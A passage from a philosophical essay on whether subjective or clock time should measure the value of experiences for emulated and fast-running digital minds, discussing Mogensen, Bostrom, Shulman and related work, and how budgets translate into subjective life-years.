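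Lee thinks the closest thing to felt duration is how long an experience seems, in retrospect, to have lasted. He admits that this is awkward, because the impression can change from one minute to the next, and someone disoriented by severe pain may not form one at all. A promise that a coming hour of pain will seem short afterwards also wouldn't comfort anyone much.

Lee's argument also raises a problem for using clock time to measure experience. The moments in five minutes of steady pain can be matched one to one with those in fifteen minutes of the same pain, so that each moment feels just like its partner. If clock time isn't part of how the pain feels, Lee sees no difference between the two experiences themselves. He accepts this, and warns that any ethical theory that adds up pleasure and pain may then lack a clear quantity to add. Many people would sooner reject Lee's view of experience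 than believe that the longer pain contains no more pain.

### Minds without a common unit

Computed duration avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how long anything feels. Two runs of one emulation go through the same steps, so their relative speed is a simple ratio, as it is for an emulation and its original brain.

Clock speed is only a convenient guide to this ratio. Better software might produce the same brain activity with a tenth of the operations, for example by skipping inactive neurons. The emulation would then run up to ten times as fast at the same clock speed. Even BrainScaleS, whose analogue circuits don't work in clocked steps, has a definite speedup, because its artificial neurons go through the same changes as real ones. Bostrom makes subjective time proportional to clock speed only when other things are equal, which they usually aren't between different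 programs.

When two minds have different designs, there may be no steps to match, because one might use a few complicated operations where the other uses many simple ones. Mogensen raises this problem for the speed-of-thought theory, which requires a measure of how much thinking takes place. Human minds are probably similar enough for rough comparisons. But the more two minds differ, the more comparing their amounts of thinking resembles asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Mogensen credits the worry that there may be no natural units of thought to Lee and to the philosopher Simon Prosser.

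Information might seem to offer a common unit, since engineers measure it in bits. Lee shows that the amount of information in an experience could mean at least four things:

- how improbable the perceived scene was beforehand, which is the sense used in information theory
- how large a representation the mind uses, for example how many yes-or-no questions one would have to answer to describe it
- how finely the mind can distinguish events in space or time
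- how many events it perceives that could serve as cues to the passage of time

These measures can give different results, and Lee doubts that all of them are well defined for every kind of experience. They also fit felt duration badly. Hearing has much finer timing than vision, but time doesn't feel slower in hearing than in vision. Closing one's eyes shuts out much information without making time seem to speed up. Lee thinks that a brain might use the flow of information to keep track of time, as a person might use a dripping tap, but that the flow still wouldn't be the same thing as felt duration. A creature with rich experiences but no internal clock would have plenty of information without any sense of duration.

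Frames pose a similar problem, even for one human. Herzog and colleagues' windows would give about two frames a second, the alpha rhythm 8 to 12, and flicker fusion about 60. A flycatcher's flicker-fusion rate is 2.4 times a human's, but the ratios for its other rates might be quite different. Subjective time may even differ between senses. Lee cites evidence that when an unexpected sound seems to last longer than it does, a light flickering at that moment doesn't appear to flicker more slowly.

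Schukraft handles uncertainty about animals by looking for agreement among many imperfect measures. He considers 13, including the distance between neurons and the speed of nerve fibres, and estimates that normal rates of experience vary by no more than a factor of 100 across animals, with humans near the middle. This method is reasonable for comparing creatures that all have neurons, but it would be much less useful for comparing a human with a computer. A computer's signals travel millions of times faster, but it may have to do far more work for each step of thought.

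Shulman and Bostrom's argument does not need a common unit when it concerns a single emulation. If an emulation pays for a tenfold speedup, it gets ten times as many subjective years per calendar year by its own previous standard, and those years can be related to human years because its brain was copied from a human's. A mind designed from scratch could also say how many times faster it had become after buying better hardware, as long as its program stayed the same. But without a human original, it would not know how many subjective years it had per calendar year before the speedup. Its price per subjective year could not be compared with a human's until someone had decided what counts as a year in a mind like that.

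## Is the same life worth as much when it is run faster?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer yes with their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. Under this principle, when the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. They offer it as an example of the ethical claims that fast minds might call for, and say they do not argue for it. They think familiar norms don't settle the question, because subjective time hardly varies among humans. A rule against discriminating between brains and computers wouldn't settle it either, because it would establish that a fast emulation's happiness counts, but not how much happiness the emulation has in an hour.

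The main alternative is the wall-clock view, on which an hour filled with happiness contains the same amount of happiness at any speed. For an experience of steady intensity *I* that lasts *t* hours by the clock, the two views give

subjective-time view: value = *I* × *k* × *t*

wall-clock view: value = *I* × *t*

For ordinary human lives, *k* is 1 and the views agree, so only unusual cases can test them. Mogensen argues mainly against counting felt duration, rather than against counting the amount of experience a mind goes through, but the thought experiment that many people find most persuasive supports counting either one.

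### One life at several speeds

Mogensen imagines a woman called Simone. From birth, tiny probes throughout her nervous system record everything it does, down to the molecules. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, changing only the clock speed of the hardware. Each run has the same computations and experiences in the same order. One run finishes in less than an hour, while another takes decades.

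Many people judge that Simone's experiences make the life equally good in every run. Simone can't tell how fast the computer is running, and every joy and pain feels the same at any speed. If the lives are equally good, clock duration can't determine how good they are, because it differs enormously between runs. The natural explanation is that subjective duration matters, since it is the same in every run.

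This intuition appeared online well before Mogensen's article. In the forum discussion *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) reasoned that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter just as much however fast a computer runs them. Pablo Stafforini suggested in the same discussion that running an experience faster makes it denser but doesn't change the amount of pain in it.

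Mogensen grants that if the lives were equally good, subjective duration would plausibly explain why. The dispute is over whether they are, and Mogensen considers two reasons to think so. One is that Simone could not tell the lives apart, and the other is that the same computation takes place each time.

### Lives that feel the same

Two experiences can seem alike at the end without being equally bad. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes may be in the same state of mind as someone who has been in pain for one minute and falsely remembers the other five, but the six-minute pain is still worse. Mogensen therefore requires two indistinguishable experiences to match throughout, so we have to decide which moments of one to compare with which moments of the other.

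If we compare Simone's two lives by the clock, they are easy to tell apart, because after half an hour she may be middle-aged in the fast run but is still a newborn in the slow one. If we compare them by stage of life, they match perfectly, but Mogensen objects that comparing them this way already assumes that subjective time is the right way to line them up.

A defender might say that the lives are indistinguishable as long as some way of pairing their moments makes them match. Mogensen answers with a mind that exists for one second and feels a constant pain throughout. Its memory lasts only a few milliseconds, so it never has any sense of how long the pain has gone on. Now suppose that the same mind exists for two seconds instead. We can pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment

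*f*(*t*) = 2*t*

of the longer one. The moment at 0.3 seconds goes with the moment at 0.6 seconds, and as in Lee's pairing of shorter and longer pains, each moment feels exactly like its partner. Yet the two-second pain seems worse. If so, experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

A reader of *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* wondered whether the definition was flawed, since the numbers between 0 and 1 can be paired with those between 0 and 2 even though the second range is twice as long. Mogensen replied that the definition also requires the subject to be unable to tell the paired moments apart. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't rule out other ways of showing that Simone's lives are equally good.

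### Why two seconds of pain could be worse

Bostrom's account of subjective time also implies that the two-second pain is worse. Neurons have to keep firing to sustain an unchanging pain, as they do to sustain the meditator's single idea. If 100 million neurons sustain the pain and each fires ten times a second, one second of pain takes a billion spikes and two seconds take two billion. Simone's fast and slow lives, by contrast, involve the same number of spikes.

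One can therefore consistently hold that the two-second pain is worse and that Simone's lives are equally good. Mogensen's example shows that indistinguishable experiences need not be equally bad, which is compatible with subjective time being what counts. Whether we count subjective or objective time would affect our conclusion about the example only if the two-second mind were running at half speed, so that its pain took no more neural activity than the one-second pain. It is much less obvious that the longer pain would then be worse.

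Pruss (2020) presents a similar conflict as a paradox. Ten minutes of a steady pleasure seem to be worth about twice as much as five. But one way to make five minutes of pleasure last ten is to slow a person's whole life to half speed, and this shouldn't change how much the pleasure is worth. Pruss once thought the paradox might go away if time came in tiny indivisible units, but the slowed pleasure would fill twice as many of those units, which suggests it should be worth twice as much.

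On Bostrom's account, ten minutes of one person's life are worth twice as much as five minutes of another's if both run at the same speed, because twice as much happens in the brain. Slowing someone down adds minutes but no brain activity, so the extra minutes add no value.

However, neural activity can't be a general measure of pain, because a brain that used twice as many spikes to produce the same feeling would presumably not be in twice as much pain. In the forum discussion, Tomasik says that extra parallel computation counts only if it enhances conscious feelings. Neural activity is more useful for comparing two runs of the same mind that differ only in speed.

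This measure also wouldn't work for a pain that involved no activity. Bostrom would call such a state unconsciousness. Anyone who thinks a completely static physical state could be painful would need another measure, most obviously clock time.

### What a Turing machine leaves out

The other reason to think Simone's lives are equally good is that they both run the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves through a series of configurations according to fixed rules. The model specifies the order of the configurations but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is a computation of this kind, its speed shouldn't affect the mind or how well its life goes.

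Mogensen thinks this argument mistakes a limitation of the model for a fact about minds. Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued in 1995 that a full account of thinking must describe how mental processes unfold in real time, and they took this as an objection to computational theories of mind. Defenders of those theories replied that one can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation, so both sides accept that the model alone is incomplete. Conscious experience also unfolds in time, so the model's omission of clock time can't show that clock time is irrelevant to experience.

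The order of states may not be enough. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a computer running an algorithm with a description of the same algorithm on a wall. Both preserve the order of the steps, but they seem to be different processes. If order were all that mattered, a complete printout of Simone's brain states might count as another life.

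Most people would want the states to occur one after another, with each causing the next. Both of Simone's runs meet that requirement, so it can be met at different speeds.

Campero and colleagues also discuss a proposal by J. Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein about real-time computing, in which correct timing is part of the task. A robot that works out how to catch a falling mug one second too late has failed, even if its calculation is correct. If consciousness depended on timing in this way, a fast run and a slow run might not be the same computation. But the correct timing can be relative to the environment. If Simone's virtual world speeds up with her, she can still catch any mug she would have caught at the slower speed.

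The argument from computation can also be made about brains. If two brains went through the same physical events, one of them twice as fast in every respect, many people would still judge their experiences equally valuable. Mogensen's objection applies here too, because a description that leaves out speed can't show that speed is irrelevant. However, even if experience takes time, it doesn't follow that an experience is worth more when it takes longer. These rebuttals weaken the case that Simone's lives are equally good, but they give no reason to think that the slow life is better.

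### A slow mind as a fast mind with pauses

Bostrom has an argument for subjective time that doesn't depend on whether Simone could tell her lives apart. If technicians halt the computer running an emulation and keep the state of its mind in memory, the emulation's desires shouldn't gain moral weight during the halt. Otherwise, an emulation could make any wish as important as it liked by staying suspended for long enough.

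Bostrom then observes that we can think of a slow emulation as a fast one that pauses after every clock cycle. An emulation that would otherwise run at *k* = 1,000 runs at human speed if it computes for one nanosecond in every thousand. If a pause of a century adds nothing, many short pauses shouldn't add anything either. The slow emulation therefore gets the same moral weight per cycle as the fast one, and a thousandth as much per hour. Bostrom applies this argument to desires, but similar reasoning would apply to pleasure and pain.

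In a related example without computers, someone wants it to be ethically important that they become king, then falls into a dreamless sleep for many thousands of years. If the desire gained weight with clock time, it would eventually outweigh everyone else's desire not to have this person as ruler, even though nothing had happened during the sleep to strengthen the claim. Bostrom compares the case to destroying the sleeper's brain at the start and building an exact replica at the end. For the same reason, people revived from cryonic storage would not deserve special treatment for the years they spent frozen.

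The sleeping king example shows that unconscious time adds no value to a life. Supporters of the wall-clock view can accept this because they count only the time during which a mind is conscious. They need to reject the claim that a slow mind can be treated like a paused one.

That step works best for ordinary digital hardware, where a slower clock mainly makes the circuits wait longer between ticks. A circuit that waits a nanosecond differs little physically from one that waits a century, except in the length of the wait.

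One reply is that the experience continues while the circuits wait. Mogensen suggests, in discussing human perception, that consciousness might work like a liquid-crystal display, which keeps showing one image until the next replaces it. If digital minds worked this way, a slower clock would make each moment of pain last longer. But then it is hard to explain why experience wouldn't also continue through a long pause. Campero and colleagues quote their co-author Derek Shiller, who asks what happens if someone pauses a computation midway through an experience and leaves it for 1,000 years. The experience might last the whole period, or the subject might feel nothing. Shiller also asks about a machine whose clock ticks once every thousand years. If experience continues between ordinary ticks, it should presumably continue between these too, unless it fades after a certain time.

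Supporters of the wall-clock view could instead count only the time when the circuits are active. Suppose two computers each run the same emulation at human speed, in updates that each cover 100 microseconds of brain time. One finishes each update in a microsecond and waits for the remaining 99, while the other works for the full 100. The two emulations think the same thoughts at the same pace and describe their pain in the same words. If only active time counts, the pain on the slower chip is 100 times as bad. An engineer could then remove 99% of an emulation's suffering by installing a faster chip that spent most of its time idle, but few people would believe that the emulation was better off.

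The pause argument also has limits, because many slow minds never pause. If a single processor updates 86 billion neurons in turn, each neuron is idle most of the time, but the processor is always updating one of them. Calling this a fast mind with pauses assumes that it makes no difference whether neurons are updated together or one after another. That may be true, but Bostrom's argument doesn't establish it.

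The pause argument fails more clearly for analogue hardware. An engineer could design circuits like those of BrainScaleS but with voltages that changed a thousand times more slowly, and the network would go through the same changes without ever stopping. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics that answers a 2023 draft of Mogensen's article, gives a biological version in which a warlock's spell slows every process in a person's body without pausing any of them. Campero and colleagues discuss the view that only analogue systems can be conscious. If that view were right, the pause argument would not apply to any machine that could have experiences.

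Someone could try to extend the argument with a digital emulation that imitates the slowed analogue brain in very short steps and pauses. An engineer could make the imitation as close as anyone liked by shortening the steps, and it would be odd if the emulation and the brain had very different amounts of pain. But this relies on much the same intuition as Simone's case, that the same sequence of experiences counts equally however the hardware spreads it over time.

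### What the wall-clock view implies

Mogensen's article criticizes the case for felt duration but doesn't offer a separate argument for clock time. Both measures might be wrong, but clock time is the obvious replacement, and it has some surprising consequences.

| Case | Speedup *k* | Subjective time | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80-year life run in an hour | about 700,000 | 80 years | 1 hour |
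| A year of torture run in half a minute | about 1,000,000 | 1 year | about 32 seconds |
| A minute of torture spread over a year | about 1/526,000 | 1 minute | 1 year |

Suppose the 80-year life, with its childhood, friendships and career, is happy throughout. On the wall-clock view, its happiness is worth no more than that of an equally happy hour in a human life. To get as much happiness on this view as a human gets in 80 happy years, the mind would have to run for 80 calendar years and live through about 56 million subjective years.

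The wall-clock view is harder to accept in the case of slowed torture. Over a year, the victim has a minute's worth of thoughts and afterwards remembers a minute of pain, but on this view the torture is as bad as a year of equally intense torture at human speed. The view also implies that running a subjective year of torture a million times faster would make it almost harmless, even though the victim would still go through every hour of it.

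These results affect how a well-meaning owner should run digital minds. On the wall-clock view, running a mind faster through an unavoidable painful episode reduces its suffering, and running it slower through a happy one increases its happiness. Slowing a mind down would also save money. At the illustrative prices of $100 a year for storage and $900 for processing at human speed, a mind running at *k* = 0.001 would cost $100.90 a year instead of $1,000 and, on this view, have just as much happiness.

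This has no obvious stopping point. At a billionth of human speed, a mind experiences about three hundredths of a second in a calendar year. On the wall-clock view, if the experience is pleasant and continues throughout, it amounts to a full year of pleasure, but the amount drops to zero if the machine stops completely. On the subjective-time view, the amount shrinks steadily as the mind slows down, with no sudden drop at the end. A supporter of clock time could say that experience disappears below some minimum speed, but would then have to explain why it disappears at that speed.

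Another objection to clock time comes from special relativity. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time passes between two events, so the total amount of pain might seem to depend on who is measuring it. Mogensen avoids this problem by using proper time, the time shown by an ideal clock travelling with the person in pain. If a passenger on a ship moving at 87% of the speed of light has a headache for one hour by the ship's clock, about two hours pass on Earth, but all observers can agree that the ship's clock advanced by one hour. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the wall-clock view, as long as the clock moves with the hardware.

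### Counting by the person

*The Subject in Subjective Time* develops the intuition behind these cases with a virtual-reality game from the television series *Rick and Morty*. A player puts on a headset, lives through decades as someone else, and takes the headset off a few minutes later. The thesis compares this game with two others that also last a few minutes by the clock. In one, the player experiences only those few minutes. The other is the same, except that the player also receives false memories of having lived for decades.

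If average happiness is the same in each game, the wall-clock view gives all three players the same amount of happiness. But a few minutes of play and several decades of life seem very different, even if the player knows it is a game and shares it with friends and family. The thesis makes the same point about pain, rejecting half a second of agony that contains a million subjective years as a way to avoid one second of the same agony at normal speed. Fitting a million years into half a second would require a speedup of about 63 trillion, far beyond any hardware discussed so far. At *k* = 1,000,000, half a second would contain nearly six days of agony, which is still a poor exchange for one second.

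The thesis also raises a problem for its own position. The two views agree about how good each moment is and disagree only about how to add the moments up, so a supporter of subjective time can't point to any moment that the wall-clock view has missed. This makes the fast player's decades look uncomfortably like those of the player with false memories, whose sense of a long past adds nothing to the few minutes actually lived. There is still an important difference between them, because the fast player's brain really did go through decades of activity.

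To explain why that activity should count, the thesis distinguishes two ways of thinking about well-being. On a "container" view, what matters is the amount of well-being in the world, and people are the places where it is found. On a "subject" view, well-being matters because it is good for someone. Let *E*(*t*) be how good a mind's experience is at clock time *t*, and let *T*(*t*) be how far the mind has got through its mental life. The container view naturally adds up well-being over clock time:

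total = ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*

The subject view adds it up over the life of the subject:

total = ∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

Here *T*′(*t*) is the rate at which the mind runs, which is *k* for an emulation at a constant speed. An hour of clock time at a steady 5 units of happiness per hour and *k* = 1,000 gives 5 units by the first formula and 5,000 by the second. The second formula equals ∫ *E* d*T*, so replaying a life at another speed doesn't change its total.

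The thesis reports a conversation in which Mogensen questioned whether people should identify with the stream of thought that *T* measures. They might identify at least as much with their feelings, in which case faster thinking would not mean that more of the person was present to feel the pain.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that people measure other brain processes by how much happens. Suppose a brain processes 100 molecules of a hormone, one at a time, taking a millisecond for each. At half speed, it still processes 100 molecules. But someone who took a snapshot every tenth of a millisecond and added up the molecules in all the snapshots would count 1,000 at full speed and 2,000 at half speed. Nobody would conclude that the slower brain had processed more hormone. The thesis suggests that adding up moments of experience by clock time makes the same mistake.

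The comparison helps only if experience is like a flow. Pain might be more like temperature, which has a level at each moment but no amount that passes through. The formula has a similar weakness. It gives a precise way to count subjective time if a mind's progress through its life is the right thing to count, but it doesn't show that it is. The thesis describes its answer as feeling incomplete, and lists unchanging mental states of different lengths as a possible counterexample. The thesis appears to be the fullest reply to Mogensen so far, and no direct reply to the 2025 article seems to have appeared in a journal by late 2026.

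### Desires and a painted wall

Pleasure and pain may not be all that makes a life go well. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes better when the world is the way they want it to be, even if they never find out. Theories of felt duration barely apply to this, because a desire can be satisfied without the person feeling anything. Bostrom uses an example called the Wall to argue that duration matters for satisfied desires too.

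Alice and Bob each live for only two hours. They are alike in every way that matters ethically. Alice spends both hours wanting a certain wall to be yellow. Bob spends the first hour wanting it to be blue and the second wanting it to be green. All three desires are equally strong and well informed. Long after both have died, someone must paint the wall a single colour and has no other desires to consider.

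If it doesn't matter how long a desire lasts, the three colours are equally good, since each satisfies one desire and frustrates two. Bostrom objects that this is unfair to Alice because it gives more weight to Bob's welfare than to hers. Yellow would give her everything she ever wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted.

If satisfying one of Bob's desires is as good for him as satisfying Alice's only desire is for her, then satisfying both of his would presumably be better still. Bob could then gain more than Alice simply because he changed his mind. Bostrom then imagines Bob's favourite colour drifting gradually from blue to green. If each slightly different preference counted as a separate desire, Bob would have infinitely many, and the desires of a thousand people who wanted yellow could never outweigh his.

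Bostrom proposes giving one unit of weight to each point-individual, or subjective minute, that holds a desire. Yellow gets 120 units, blue 60 and green 60, so the painter should choose yellow. If a second person like Bob joins them, all three colours tie at 120 units. With three people like Bob, blue and green get 180 each and beat yellow. Bostrom's paper gives this last total as 160, but three times 60 is 180, and the error doesn't change the conclusion.

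The general rule is that a desire's weight is proportional to its subjective duration, other things being equal. Other differences between desires also matter a great deal, as in Bostrom's example of a sailor called Simbad, who wanted a burial at sea all his life but decided in his last week that he would rather lie beside his wife and relatives. The older desire lasted far longer, but the new one may be better informed, or may show that he had really wanted a fitting end to his life all along. Bostrom accepts that if no explanation of this kind applies, a person concerned only with satisfying desires should bury Simbad at sea.

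The Wall gives a reason to think that duration matters, but not that subjective duration matters, because Alice and Bob live at the same speed. Suppose Alice is an emulation running at *k* = 1,000. Her two hours by the clock now contain 120,000 subjective minutes, so her desire for yellow gets 120,000 units, and it would take 2,000 people like Bob to match it. If the rule counted clock time instead, her desire would still get 120 units. Bostrom relies on the suspended emulation and the sleeping king to choose between these figures. The argument for measuring desires in subjective time therefore has the same weakness as the argument for measuring pain that way, because both move from paused minds to slow ones.

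It also seems less natural to multiply the weight of a desire by speed. If two people each want their children to be safe, it isn't obvious that the one who thinks faster has more at stake. Bostrom compares longer desires to the needs of people who live longer. They need more bread over a lifetime because they have to eat on more days, but they aren't more worthy of it. However, people need new bread each day, whereas painting a wall once satisfies Alice's desire for every minute she has it. Bostrom also mentions a version of the theory that divides a desire's weight by the length of the person's life. If that length were measured in subjective time, speeding Alice up would add nothing to the weight of a lifelong desire.

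Another difficulty is that people aren't thinking about most of their desires most of the time. According to Bostrom, these desires can't gain weight while the person is unconscious, or the sleeping king would have a claim to the throne. But if they gain weight whenever the person is conscious of anything, a sleeper's wish to visit the Moon gains no weight in dreamless sleep and a great deal during a dream about chess. Bostrom finds this implausible and leans towards counting only desires present in the person's mind. This brings the theory closer to the view that only experiences matter, which Bostrom doesn't adopt.

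Other goods may not depend on duration. *The Subject in Subjective Time* points out that a life contains the same number of achievements at any speed. An emulation that wrote three novels in an hour would have written as many as one that took thirty years. So even if clock time were the right measure of pleasure and pain, the faster life's achievements would be worth as much as the slower one's.

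## How does near-linear cost change what wealth can buy?

How much a digital mind gains from near-linear cost is easiest to see by comparison with what extra money does for humans.

### What more money does for humans

Economists often describe the benefits of income with a logarithm:

well-being = *A* + *b* × ln(income)

Here *A* and *b* are constants. On this formula, doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of well-being, about 0.69*b*. The happiness researcher Matthew Killingsworth expects people earning $25,000 and $50,000 to differ in well-being as much as people earning $100,000 and $200,000, although the second gap is four times as large in dollars (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2021). An extra dollar adds an eighth as much well-being for someone earning $200,000 as for someone earning $25,000.

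Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, tested the formula by asking 33,391 employed Americans, at random moments on their smartphones, how they felt. Across 1.7 million answers, reported well-being rose almost linearly with the logarithm of household income, with the same slope above $80,000 as below it. Earlier studies had found that feelings stopped improving at about $75,000, but they used yes-or-no questions, and over 70% of the poorest people's answers were already the best possible. Income accounts for only about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction and less than 1% of the variation in momentary feelings.

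The pattern seems to continue among the very rich. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) added two groups of wealthy people, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that they rated their lives close to 6 out of 7 on average, compared with just above 4 for people on low incomes. This may be because happy people earn more, but lottery winners provide some evidence that money itself helps. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* that, more than a decade later, winners of large prizes in Sweden were still more satisfied with their lives than similar players. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

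Money buys extra years much less reliably. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014* (Chetty, Stepner and colleagues, 2016) linked 1.4 billion tax records to death records. At age 40, men in the richest 1% had a life expectancy 14.6 years higher than men in the poorest 1%, and the gap for women was 10.1 years. But each further gain went with a larger rise in income. Rises from $14,000 to $20,000, from $161,000 to $224,000, and from $224,000 to $1.95 million each went with 0.7 to 0.9 more years of life. The last step takes nearly 290 times as many dollars as the first. It also multiplies income almost ninefold, while the other two raise it by about 40%, so at the top life expectancy rises even more slowly than the logarithm of income. At that rate, doubling a very high income goes with about three more months of life.

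Rich people probably don't buy most of those years either. Hagen, Laun and colleagues (2025), in *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, found that the gap in life expectancy between Swedish men at the top and bottom of the income distribution grew from 3.5 years in the 1960s to 10.9 in the 2010s, even though incomes became more equal until about 1990. They suspect that richer people took up healthier habits sooner. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016), in *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, found no evidence that winning the Swedish lottery affected how long adults lived. They could rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even one sixth as large as the correlation between wealth and mortality would suggest. They conclude that wealth is not a major cause of the gap in affluent countries with extensive safety nets. Wealth may matter more in countries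 without them.

### What more money does for a digital mind

Let *W* be a digital mind's budget for one calendar year and *p* the price of a subjective year. As long as *p* stays constant,

subjective years = *W*/*p*

Doubling the budget therefore doubles the number of years.

At higher speeds each increment costs more. Suppose that this begins at a speed *k*₀, which costs *W*₀ a year, and that cost then grows as *k* to the power *a*:

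*W* = *W*₀ × (*k*/*k*₀)^*a*

Solving for the speed gives

*k* = *k*₀ × (*W*/*W*₀)^(1/*a*)

A mind lives *k* subjective years per calendar year, so the number of subjective years it lives grows as *W* to the power 1/*a*. The elasticity *a* was 1.76 for the fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 and about 4 for the speeds on sale in 2024. If *a* is 1.5, doubling the budget gives the mind 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, times as many subjective years.

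| What the budget buys | Twice the budget | 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being, logarithmic | one fixed step up | about ten such steps |
| Digital life-years, linear cost | × 2 | × 1,000 |
| Digital life-years, *a* = 1.5 | × 1.59 | × 100 |
| Digital life-years, *a* = 4 | × 1.19 | × 5.6 |

Even the last row has no upper limit, so it overstates what a mind near its top speed can gain by spending more. If some of the work cannot be divided among processors, a mind has a maximum speed that it cannot exceed on any budget. A mind already at half that speed gains only a third more life by doubling its spending on processors.

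The table compares different things, since the human row measures how good life is and the digital rows measure how much of it there is. Digital minds would presumably get diminishing returns from comforts too. But they could respond by buying more years instead of more comforts. Suppose a mind spends *c* dollars per subjective year on comforts, and a year with those comforts is worth *u*(*c*). Its budget buys *W*/(*p* + *c*) years, so its total well-being is

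*W* × *u*(*c*)/(*p* + *c*)

The best choice of *c* doesn't depend on *W*. If *p* is $1,000 and *u*(*c*) is ln(*c*/100), the mind does best to spend about $864 per subjective year on comforts, whether it has $1 million or $2 million. At that rate, $1 million buys about 536 subjective years and $2 million buys about 1,073, all equally comfortable. Total well-being is then proportional to wealth, even though well-being within each year rises with the logarithm of spending on comforts, as it does with human income.

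Humans seem to want to spend their money in a similar way. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites an argument by Hall and Jones that extra consumption loses value quickly as societies get richer, while extra years of life remain valuable, so people spend a growing share of their income on health. However, medicine can add only a few years to their lives.

A constant price may still be high. A subjective year on the supercomputer El Capitan might cost $69 million, which few minds could afford. But a very rich human might pay at least as much for an extra year of life. An American household making $1.95 million a year instead of $224,000 would take about 40 years to earn an extra $69 million, and on Chetty and colleagues' figures, the higher income goes with less than one extra year of life. If income causes only part of that difference, the human pays even more per year.

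### One life, a thousand copies or a thousand calendar years

If a subjective year costs the same at any speed, a given sum buys the same number of years whether it is spent on copying a mind, running it for longer or speeding it up. With a speedup, a mind that already exists gets all of those years within one calendar year.

A shorter calendar span leaves less time for outside dangers, such as wars or a fire in the data centre. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, calculate that someone with a 0.13% chance of dying each year, the American rate at about age 30, has a 27% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. A digital mind with the same risk per calendar year would have a 99.87% chance of completing 1,000 subjective years at *k* = 1,000. Running faster would only bring on internal dangers sooner, such as mental breakdowns that became likelier with each subjective year.

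Shulman and Bostrom put more weight on who receives the years, because person-affecting views favour existing minds over new copies. In the strictest version, an act is good only if it benefits people who already exist or will exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject this version because it gives no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But milder views that give existing people extra weight would also favour speeding up existing minds over making copies.

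Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that someone can think creating happy people is neutral without believing that every good act must benefit somebody. This distinction does not undermine the case for speed, because giving an existing mind more good years counts as a benefit on either view.

It is less clear that copying benefits only new people. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a person has reason to care about every future mind that continues their psychology, even if there are several at once. They ask which of these plans is best for someone about to become an upload:

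| Plan | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | none |
| A+ | 4 years | 1 year |
| B | 3 years | 3 years |

A+ seems at least as good for the person as A, because it only adds a good year. B seems better than A+, because it gives up one year to gain two, so B must be better than A. If years in separate copies add up like this, running 1,000 copies for a year is worth as much to the original as living 1,000 subjective years at high speed, and speed has no special advantage over copying.

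Gustafsson and Kosonen reject a rival view that treats splitting as a lottery in which the person has an equal chance of becoming each copy. On that view, 1,000 copies that each live for one year are worth only one year to the original. Buying speed is safer than buying copies for anyone unsure which view is right, because all the years belong to one life that never splits.

### Super-beneficiaries

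Shulman and Bostrom introduced the term "super-beneficiary" as a more polite name for something like Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A being that is efficient enough at turning resources into well-being is a super-beneficiary even if it takes nothing from anyone.

Speed is one of nine routes that Shulman and Bostrom list. A digital mind might also live more cheaply, spend more of its time in pleasure, or feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Its preferences might be very easy to satisfy, or very strong. It might achieve more and have deeper friendships, be a more efficient size than a human mind, or be copied rapidly. The gains from several of these routes could multiply. A mind that paid a tenth as much for each year and enjoyed it twice as much would get 20 times as much well-being per dollar,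 as long as it still had more years to buy.

Speed makes those subjective years available, but doesn't make them cheaper. In the linear range a subjective year costs *p* at any speed, so a fast mind gets no more well-being per dollar from its hardware than a slow one. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (Mathers, 2022) correctly describes fast minds as producing more well-being per unit of time, but Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries by how much well-being they get from resources. A digital mind is efficient in this sense if *p* is low, and speed keeps it efficient as its budget grows, because a slow digital mind with a large budget would have to spend most of it on comforts, as a human does.

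Mathers thinks Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheap to support, beyond an expectation that hardware prices will keep falling. If *p* stayed above the cost of a human life, a digital mind with an ordinary income would get less from it than a human would. A wealthy digital mind might still get more from its last million dollars than a human millionaire would.

Mathers's best-known worry about the list concerns copying. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they describe is rapid reproduction, through which digital minds could come to outnumber humans. A large population might have more total well-being even if none of its members were unusually efficient, and its size would not show that the population as a whole used resources better than humans do. Mathers acknowledges that the passage on copying may just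 be in the wrong part of the paper.

The first half of this objection doesn't apply to speed, because one individual gets all the extra years. The second half may still apply. A mind that uses 1,000 times as much hardware to live 1,000 times as much life has more well-being but is no more efficient. The claim about efficiency depends on comparing a human and a digital mind with the same budget. The digital mind gets more well-being from that budget only if subjective years are affordable and the later ones are worth having.

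### Is the thousandth year worth as much as the first?

People don't usually value years of life in proportion to their number. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom captures this in a model of human life extension, which leaves digital minds aside. He makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 1 − *γ*, with *γ* = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of heads is above 60%.

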